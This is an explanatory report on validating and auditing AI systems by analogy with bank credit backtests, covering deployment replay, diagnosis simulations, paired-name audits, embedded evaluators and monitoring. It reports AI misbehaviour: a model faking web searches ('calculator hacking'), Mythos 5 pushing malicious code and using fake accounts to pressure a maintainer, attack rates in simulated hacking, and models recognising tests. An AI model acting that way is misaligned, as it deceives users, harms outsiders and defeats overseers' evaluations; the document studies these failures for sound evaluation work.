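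The drawback is that a bank asking a model today which borrowers will default within a year must wait a year to score its forecasts. OpenAI released four successive GPT-5 models for ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026, so the bank might well have replaced the model by then. Questions that resolve sooner shorten the wait, but a model that forecasts next month's inflation well isn't necessarily good at forecasting defaults a year ahead. Once enough outcomes have arrived, the bank can use the same statistics as for a default-prediction model, including a binomial test or fixed zones like those of the Basel traffic-light test. The stored forecasts can also serve as a clean control for later models, as stored forecasts did for GPT-5.5.

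Few of the loan assistant's answers are forecasts, because most customers ask about fees, documents and what they should do. One exception is a reply about how long an approval will take, which the bank could compare with its own records. Those records are not on the web, so leakage would be a smaller concern than with unemployment figures.

### Replaying past conversations

For such questions, the bank can take an old conversation with the previous assistant, cut it off after one of the customer's messages, and have the new assistant write the next reply. This is similar to running a loan-default model on last year's loans, but differs in an important way.

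A new credit model can be tested on last year's loans because the probability it assigns now doesn't affect whether those borrowers defaulted. Testing a new assistant on past conversations is harder, because what a customer does next depends on what the assistant told them. Suppose the old assistant wrongly said that early repayment was free, and the customer repaid, was charged 1%, and complained. If the new assistant states the fee correctly, the record doesn't show how this customer would have reacted, because it contains only what followed the old reply. They might have waited until the fee lapsed, or asked a further question that the new assistant would have got wrong.

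The bank can still judge the new reply itself. Suppose it replays 1,000 questions about fees, checks both assistants' replies against the tariff that applied on the day, and finds that the old assistant was wrong 70 times and the new one 50 times. Because both answered the same questions, the bank can look only at those that one assistant got right and the other got wrong. If the new assistant corrected 40 errors and introduced 20, the difference is 20, with a standard error of about √60, or 7.7. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Two separate samples of 1,000 questions with the same error rates would leave more doubt. The bank can run this test only if it has kept its old tariffs as well as its old conversations.

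The most detailed test of replay is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations with new models to predict how often those models would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

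They compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual prompts 7 times. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Replayed conversations also looked much less like tests to a model than OpenAI's ordinary evaluations did.

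But replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Replay gave the better prediction for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. It is therefore most useful to a bank when a new model differs markedly from the old one, but the bank doesn't know in advance whether it does.

The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched the real ones if the replay reproduced the real system faithfully, but they did not. Most of the large errors therefore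 came from differences between the test system and ChatGPT itself, and changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the differences in the test system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools make faithful replay difficult because a search or a database may return different results today. For coding assistants, Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the program files as they were at the time, a collection of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this material. The loan assistant would be easier to replay if its only tool were a search of the tariff.

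The study has limits that matter for a bank. The same grader marked the replayed and the real replies, so the results show only how well replay predicts what that grader flags. If the grader missed a kind of misbehaviour in both sets, the prediction would still look accurate. The study's categories cover forbidden content and deception, so it doesn't show whether replay can predict how often an assistant gives bad advice. Replay is also likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying one million gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

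A bank launching its first assistant has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat instead, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on these chats were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has begun to use replay alongside its other tests in its safety review before releases.

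### Patient records and simulated diagnosis

Medical records avoid part of the problem with replay because the disease a patient had does not depend on which doctor or model later reads the file. A model's diagnosis can therefore still be graded against the final one. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of past emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from the first assessment to admission, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

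A record still contains only the tests that the original doctors ordered. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) met this problem in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, when they built a simulation in which a doctor or a model has to decide what to ask and which tests to run. They based it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and a language model called the gatekeeper reveals further findings only on request.

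At first, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when someone requested a test missing from the published case. This revealed which tests the original doctors had thought unnecessary, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Because the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, an invented result could hint at it. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

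Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would then be largely the same. Physicians graded 112 diagnoses to check this judge. Cohen's kappa between the physicians and the judge was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for those by human doctors. They disagreed on five diagnoses, and the judge had been too strict on four of them.

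The system under test, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of them keeps a list of likely diagnoses, for example, while another looks for evidence against the favourite. Microsoft published results from newer models in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives these figures:

| | Journal cases | Emergency admissions |
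|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | 47% (materials not specified) |
| Physicians without reference materials | 22% | – |

The physicians were generalists working alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

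Published cases risk temporal leakage because the journal prints the diagnosis with the case. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, partly to check for memorisation, because many of them appeared after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. This before-and-after comparison suits medicine better than forecasting because diagnostic knowledge changes slowly, so recency should matter less. The newer cases might still be easier or harder than the older ones.

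For GPT-5.5, however, the score on the 56 newest cases can't rule out memorisation. The model's documented cutoff is December 2025, and Nori and colleagues were already using all 304 cases in a version of their paper dated September 2025, so GPT-5.5 could have seen every one of them in training. This doesn't prove that it remembered them, but to rule that out, Microsoft would need cases that were published after the model's cutoff or never published.

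Memory is less likely to explain some of the findings. In the earlier paper, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly on its own, with tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. As part of MAI-DxO, the same model reached 79.9% at $2,397. Anything it had memorized was available in both conditions, so memory probably doesn't explain the lower cost. Memory is also a less likely explanation for the advantage over physicians on the emergency admissions if those records were never published.

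The simulation measured whether the diagnosis was right, but it did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. A patient might have refused a test or deteriorated while waiting for it. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The journal cases are also much harder than ordinary ones, so the 83% score doesn't indicate how often the system would be right in a clinic. A credit backtest doesn't usually have this problem, because it normally covers all the loans in a grade.

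One member of the simulated panel assigns probabilities to the three most likely diagnoses. The main results in the 2025 paper concern accuracy and cost, but one could also use these probabilities to check calibration.

### Which parts of a credit backtest survive

When a bank backtests a default model, it has a stated probability for each loan, an outcome that the model did not know, and an outcome that is still valid whichever model the bank is testing. Live forecasts keep all three, but the bank has to wait for the outcomes. Each of the remaining designs lacks at least one of the three or tests a different model:

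| Design | Stated probability | Outcome unknown to the model | Outcome valid for the new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model on held-back loans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model on events before its cutoff | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Point-in-time model on later events | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for a weaker model than the one in use |
| Live forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a wait |
| Replayed conversations | Only if the tester asks for one | Usually | For facts that can be checked, but not for the customer's reaction |
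| Past patients' records | Only if the tester asks for one | Not if the case was published before the cutoff | For the diagnosis, but not for the effect of treatment |

The loan assistant's answers about fees come closest to a credit backtest, because the bank can check them against the old tariff, which doesn't depend on the assistant. If the bank also asks for a confidence figure with each replayed answer, it can check calibration in the usual way. It can't backtest advice this way, because whether a customer was right to refinance depends on what they did next and how it turned out, and the bank can learn that only from customers who received the new assistant's advice.

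## Audits of models whose outputs are text

A backtest of the loan assistant can show whether it quotes the right fee, but not whether a customer with a different name would have received better advice, because each old conversation has only one customer. An auditor can test this by sending the assistant the same request under different names and comparing the answers. The term "audit" also covers reviews in which the auditor reads the supplier's records and questions its staff without sending the model any messages.

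### Three layers

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, sort audits by what the auditor examines:

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Example for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The supplier's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management | How the supplier chose the training data |
| Model | What the model can and cannot do after its initial training, before anyone adapts it for a product | Whether the language model handles percentages reliably |
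| Application | A product's intended function, its legal compliance and its effects over time | What the bank's customers actually read |

They argue that no layer is enough on its own. The bank can't correct the supplier's choice of training data by testing its own assistant, and the supplier can't foresee what every bank will do with the model. They don't settle who should carry out the audits or how to make anyone act on the results.

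Since then, outside evaluators have started work on the first two layers at the largest AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), using drafts and other material from Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models directly. The bank still has to audit the application layer itself, because these evaluators don't see its tariff or its instructions to the assistant.

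### Sending the same question under two names

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. The same design works on a language model:

1. The auditor collects questions that customers really ask, such as which loan would suit the purchase of a used car.
2. The auditor makes two copies of each question that differ only in the customer's name. A name also hints at age and social class, so each group needs many names.
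3. Each copy goes into a new conversation, in random order and within a few days. The assistant then never sees both copies, and an update can't affect one group more than the other.
4. A program removes the names from the answers, and a grader turns each answer into measurements.
5. The auditor subtracts one measurement from the other within each pair and averages the differences.

Suppose the auditor uses 200 questions and gets these invented results:

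| Measurement | Group A | Group B | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the customer to apply | 82% | 81% | 1 point (−5 to 7) |
| Mentions a cheaper type of loan | 60% | 48% | 12 points (4 to 20) |
| Length in words | 182 | 164 | 18 (6 to 30) |
| Warmth, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 (0.06 to 0.34) |

The assistant encouraged both groups equally, so an audit that looked only at approval would find no difference. But on 44 questions it mentioned the cheaper loan only to the customer in group A, and on 20 only to the customer in group B. The difference is 24 questions, with a standard error of about √(44 + 20), or 8, so it is unlikely to be chance. The four-fifths test would not flag it, because the rates at which the assistant mentioned the loan, 48% for group B and 60% for group A, have a ratio of exactly 0.8, which just passes.

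Some differences matter more than others. An answer that leaves out a cheaper loan can cost the customer money. Eighteen extra words may be padding, and a slightly cooler tone costs no money, though it might discourage some people from applying. The auditor should choose the measurements before reading the answers, because even if the groups don't really differ on any of twenty measurements, one on average will look significant at the 5% level. The grader's mistakes also affect the result, especially if the grader can guess the group from the text.

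A paired test doesn't require the bank to know which group its customers belong to, because the auditor supplies the names. But it measures only the effect of the name. Real customers from two groups may also phrase their questions differently, and the assistant may respond to those differences.

### Random variation between runs

The assistant may write 150 words in reply to a message and 210 when it gets the same message again. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of one message, m the number of runs of each copy, and τ the standard deviation of the name's effect from one question to another. Then, for one pair,

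variance of the difference = 2σ²/m + τ²

With σ = 60 words, τ = 30 words and a single run, the standard deviation is √(7,200 + 900) = 90 words. The interval for length in the table is based on this standard deviation, which gives a standard error of 6.4 words over 200 questions.

Running each copy five times cuts the standard error to 3.4. Using the same 2,000 answers to cover 1,000 questions, with each copy run once, would cut it to 2.8. Adding new questions is therefore better than repeating the old ones, if the auditor can find them.

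Some repetition is still necessary to estimate σ. Suppose a customer complains that a friend received a much longer answer to the same question. With these numbers, two identical messages under the same name would produce answers at least 85 words apart about a third of the time, so a single pair of answers proves very little.

### An audit of written credit explanations

A customer who is refused a loan may ask why. If the bank uses a scoring model, a language model could turn that model's calculations into a readable explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system from 32,581 public loan applications and checked whether the explanation matched the score.

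They used two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, to estimate how far each fact about an applicant pushed the predicted risk up or down. The prompt listed the four strongest influences with their directions. Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, then wrote a few sentences. The audit consisted of three checks:

- The text names only factors from the list in the prompt.
- It gives each factor the right direction.
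- It names the strongest factor.

Pratama and Tseng report one case in detail. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model gave a 94% probability of default. The explanation failed all three checks:

| Factor | Estimated influence on risk | What the explanation told the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | +0.33 | Nothing |
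| Business venture | −0.07 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.06 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.01 | Raises risk |

The explanation reversed three of the four factors it named and got only the applicant's housing right. Age was not on the list in the prompt, so at most two of the reversals contradict a direction the model had been given. Omitting the size of the loan is probably worse for the applicant than the reversals, because the obvious remedy was to ask for a smaller loan and the explanation cited age and income instead.

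Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that a single case can't establish how often this happens, and they propose auditing several hundred explanations. Even if an audit of 300 found no failures, a failure rate of up to 1% would still be plausible. Phi-2 is also very small by current standards, and a newer model would probably copy four directions from a prompt more reliably. The case does show that a tightly worded prompt doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

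They recommend running the checks on every explanation and sending a fixed template instead if an explanation fails. They describe the checks as automatic and requiring no further model calls. That seems optimistic for free-form text, because a program has to identify which factor and direction a phrase like "sets this case apart" or "also increases the risk" refers to.

Passing the checks would show only that the text matched the estimated influences, and those estimates were unreliable. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors, but LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP. Previous defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen in the scoring model because the loan grade already reflected them. An explanation could therefore be faithful to the model without mentioning the old default that had lowered the applicant's grade.

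The scoring model ranked applicants very well, with an AUROC of 0.954, but exceeded two limits that Pratama and Tseng set. Its calibration error was 0.117, against a limit of 0.05. Changing the inputs by 1% moved the predicted probability by an average of 7.8 percentage points, against a limit of 5. Pratama and Tseng count the quite different explanations given to similar applicants as a third failure, though their protocol set no numerical limit for this. The model passed a test of equal error rates between groups, such as people with high and low incomes, with a result of 0.064 against a limit of 0.10. The data contained no information on race or gender, so the test did not measure discrimination on those grounds.

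### What an outside auditor cannot see

Pratama and Tseng could compare the text with the estimated influences because they had built the whole system. An auditor with black-box access can only send messages and read the replies. With a paired test, the auditor could find that the assistant mentions a cheaper loan less often to one group, but not whether the cause was the supplier's training, the bank's instructions or the documents the assistant had retrieved. The bank might therefore not know what to fix.

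Black-box tests also usually come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who receive only the finished model miss harm that arises while the company is using it internally. They also can't judge the monitoring and procedures around the model, which much of the risk depends on. Apollo Research tests AI models for a living and was preparing to work inside the companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound for a supplier's internal safeguards, but it is weaker for a bank's assistant because customers use the finished version.

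### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem while investigating an incident from July 2026, when it was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

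The model had described its target as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that belief mattered by replaying the incident in a simulation, using a design much like a paired test. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

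After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most attacks, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. A model's answers about its conduct can therefore be a poor guide to what it does. For example, if a bank's assistant says it treats all customers alike, that answer is weak evidence that it does.

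Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises. All the tools were simulated. The researchers could read the models' full reasoning, including whether they thought the tool results were real:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
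| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Recognising the test can distort these rates in either direction. If a model thinks nothing is real, it may attack more readily than it would in real use, which could be true of GPT-6 Astra. It may also behave better than usual because it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often. The later models' low attack rates may therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. Järviniemi and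 colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on the explanation.

The zeros in the table also have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack when the task is easier. Järviniemi and colleagues could see this only in the model's reasoning, which many auditors can't read. They also note that this reasoning comes from the model under investigation and that they had no clear way to verify it.

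For a paired test, the effect on the result is simple to work out. Suppose the assistant treats customers equally whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of the auditor's messages. Then

measured gap = (1 − r) · true gap

If the true gap in mentioning the cheaper loan is 12 points and r is 60%, the auditor can expect to measure a gap of 4.8 points. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about eight points, so the auditor would probably report no difference. The auditor can't correct the measured gap without knowing r.

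The hacking exercises don't show that a loan assistant would recognise an audit, because a question about a car loan contains fewer clues than a staged break-in. The auditor can further reduce the risk of recognition by using real customers' messages, which looked less like tests to a model in OpenAI's replays.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees with company equipment, desks and internal tools. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research,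 Transluce and Goodfire.

The comparison with American bank examiners holds for the desk in the building but not for much else:

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Law | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Access | The bank's records and staff | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
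| Publication | Findings about a bank normally stay confidential | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require some redactions | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the supervisor | No | No |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, whereas a bank's customers rarely learn what an examiner thinks of its models. But an examiner doesn't need the bank's permission to stay. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with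 such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic does say that it requires evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company under review.

The OpenAI agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI testing whether models try to undermine their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both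 judge that the pilot falls short of this. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it was not allowed to examine.

An outside auditor's request for records can reveal cases that a company has missed, even before the auditor publishes anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling records for METR found a fourth case in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

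### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, which partly concern how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

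METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

METR had also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that research had "not yet" accelerated by a factor of 2. In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", a comparison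 that nobody with only the public report could have made.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that "audit" is the right word for such work yet. AI companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor of the loan assistant, by contrast, can check it against a definite standard, either a tariff or a list of estimated influences.

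Readers also can't see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't repeat the work as an auditor in the older sense would.

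## What monitoring of deployed systems can show

An audit of the loan assistant tests a limited set of questions over a few days or weeks. The bank could find no fault in March and still have a faulty assistant in June if the supplier updates the language model or customers start asking about something new. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, therefore argues that banks need to test before release but should rely mainly on monitoring afterwards.

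A language model writes new text each time, so nobody can test in advance the sentences customers will read. Customers ask things the testers didn't foresee, and what they write early in a conversation changes the later answers. A bank also seldom knows how the supplier trained the model or what instructions the supplier has added. Breeden wants suppliers to notify users of every new version, but a bank that relies on these notices can't tell whether it has received them all.

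Breeden also overstates how much language models change when he describes them as continuously learning from new data. Suppliers normally keep a model's weights fixed between versions, so a validation result applies until the model, the bank's documents or the customers' questions change. Of these, the bank controls only its documents. Breeden runs a company that sells AI monitoring to lenders, and he gives reasons for his proposals but no test results.

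### A list of assertions and a fallback

Breeden proposes that a second language model check a sample of the assistant's messages:

1. People at the bank write a list of assertions that must be true of any acceptable message.
2. The second model compares each sampled message with each assertion.
3. A program archives the messages that pass and sends the questionable ones to an employee.
4. If the results cross a limit set in advance, the bank switches to a fallback.

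For the loan assistant, the list might require that any fee in a message match the tariff, that no message promise approval, and that a customer who mentions trouble paying receive the hardship team's number. Breeden prefers such assertions to a general question like "Is this message ethical?" because people then decide what counts as ethical, rather than a model that may share the assistant's biases. Even with the list, the checking model and the assistant could misread the same table in the tariff in the same way.

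The list also covers only failures that somebody thought of, and much of the reason for monitoring is that customers bring up unexpected things. So the bank would also need people to read a random sample of the messages that passed.

The fallback could be a simpler model or trained staff. Breeden wants a fallback model to handle a small share of the work all the time, so that the bank knows the model works. Staff count as a fallback only if the bank can call on them at short notice. Without a fallback, managers will be under pressure to leave a faulty assistant running. He suggests requiring the assistant to do at least as well as people in the same job, and notes that call-centre staff give wrong information surprisingly often. A bank could compare the two by applying the same assertions to its employees' messages.

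### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The common alternative is to have people review the assistant's output. Breeden considers this unreliable when errors are rare, and cites three findings from psychology:

- Attention declines during long periods of monitoring. A 1984 review by Parasuraman covered air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, and found a steeper decline when the workload was high.
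- People miss more targets when targets are rare. Researchers found this in newly trained airport screeners and in inspectors of nuclear weapons parts.
- People come to trust a system that is usually right. Doctors accept its recommendations without checking them, and drivers with automated assistance stop watching the road.

The studies suggest that reviewers will miss rare errors, but none of these people were reading chatbot messages, so we can't infer how many errors reviewers would miss. Breeden's remedy is to have the second model read the messages first, so that errors are less rare in what people see. For example, 500 of a million messages might be wrong, or one in 2,000. A checker that catches 80% of wrong messages and passes 99% of right ones would flag 400 wrong messages and about 10,000 right ones. The reviewer would then find an error in one message out of 26 instead of one in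 2,000. Most of the flagged messages would still be false alarms, so the reviewer's attention could still slip. The bank can measure this by adding messages with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

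p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Answers checked, all clean | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If each conversation has one answer, finding no failures in 3,000 answers is compatible with up to 1,000 failures in a million. This assumes that the reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 1,250 failures in a million.

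The bound is also an average over all customers. If 1% of them ask about hardship arrangements, the sample contains about 30 such answers, and a failure rate of nearly 10% in that group would still be plausible. The bank should therefore sample more heavily from the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm.

Monitoring has an advantage over a single test because the sample keeps growing. At 3,000 answers a month, a year with no errors found lowers the bound to about 0.008%. But the bank can pool the months only if the assistant stayed the same, so it has to restart the count after a major update.

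Small samples also make detection slow. If the assistant handles a million conversations a month and fails in one in 10,000, a monthly sample of 3,000 contains an average of 0.3 failures. The bank would wait more than three months, on average, to find the first failure, and by then about 330 customers would have received a bad answer.

### Has the supplier changed the model?

A bank can look for changes directly by putting the same questions to the model at regular intervals. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, describe a method that needs only the model's replies. The tester runs a fixed prompt many times, each time in a new session, sorts the replies by meaning with a collapsing function, and records the share in each class. After repeating this later, the tester can calculate the total variation distance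 between the old shares pₖ and the new shares qₖ:

D = ½ · Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no class in common. Here are invented results for a question about the early-repayment fee, with 100 runs on each date:

| Answer | At validation | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 82 |
| No fee | 8 | 14 |
| 2% | 2 | 4 |

The distance is ½ · (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.02), or 0.08. This is not enough to show that the model has deteriorated, because chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.05 from an unchanged model, and would exceed 0.10 about one time in twenty. With 300 runs on each date, the one-in-twenty limit falls to about 0.06, and a distance of 0.08 would count as evidence of a change. A bank that tests 50 prompts a month at this limit should still expect two or three false alarms a month, so it should repeat any test that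 exceeds the limit before contacting the supplier.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose such comparisons over time, but their experiments compare prompts and settings on a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one, the model classified the risk of a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt defined medium risk as debt payments of between 30% and 50% of income, and this borrower's were 40%, so the right answer was "medium risk". The model sometimes answered "high risk" instead, and how often depended strongly on the wording of the request. Telling it to review the ratio did not help.

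With one wording of the prompt, some replies began with "high risk" and then corrected themselves. These count as errors if the collapsing function reads only the first line, but every reply is scored as correct if it reads the whole text. A bank that changed this rule between two tests could mistake the resulting change in the error rate for the effect of an update by the supplier.

How the bank's software passes information to the model also affects the answers. When asked for the best music album ever, at the highest temperature tested, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% of 50 runs. If the user had first said in a separate message that they disliked that album, the share fell to 4%. When the dislike and the question were in the same message, the album did not appear in any of 300 runs. By the same calculation as for the clean answers, the upper bound on the album's true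 rate of appearance is still about 1%.

Rare answers are the hardest to track. In the version with separate messages, the model named seven different albums in 50 runs and eleven in 300, so a monthly test could easily miss a new but rare wrong answer. The distance also can't show whether a change is good or bad, since a model that improved from 90% to 99% correct would also trigger an alarm. Fixed prompts can't reveal that customers have started asking different questions, so the bank has to sort real conversations by topic and watch how each topic's share changes.

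### Outcomes for patients in Kenya

Assertions, reviewers and repeated prompts all examine text, so showing whether better text leads to better results for people requires measuring those results. The best evidence on such results comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

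Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had chosen at random which clinicians would receive it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then reported a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. Both studies measured the quality of the notes and what happened to the patients:

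| | Study of 2025 | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, judged from the notes | 16% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
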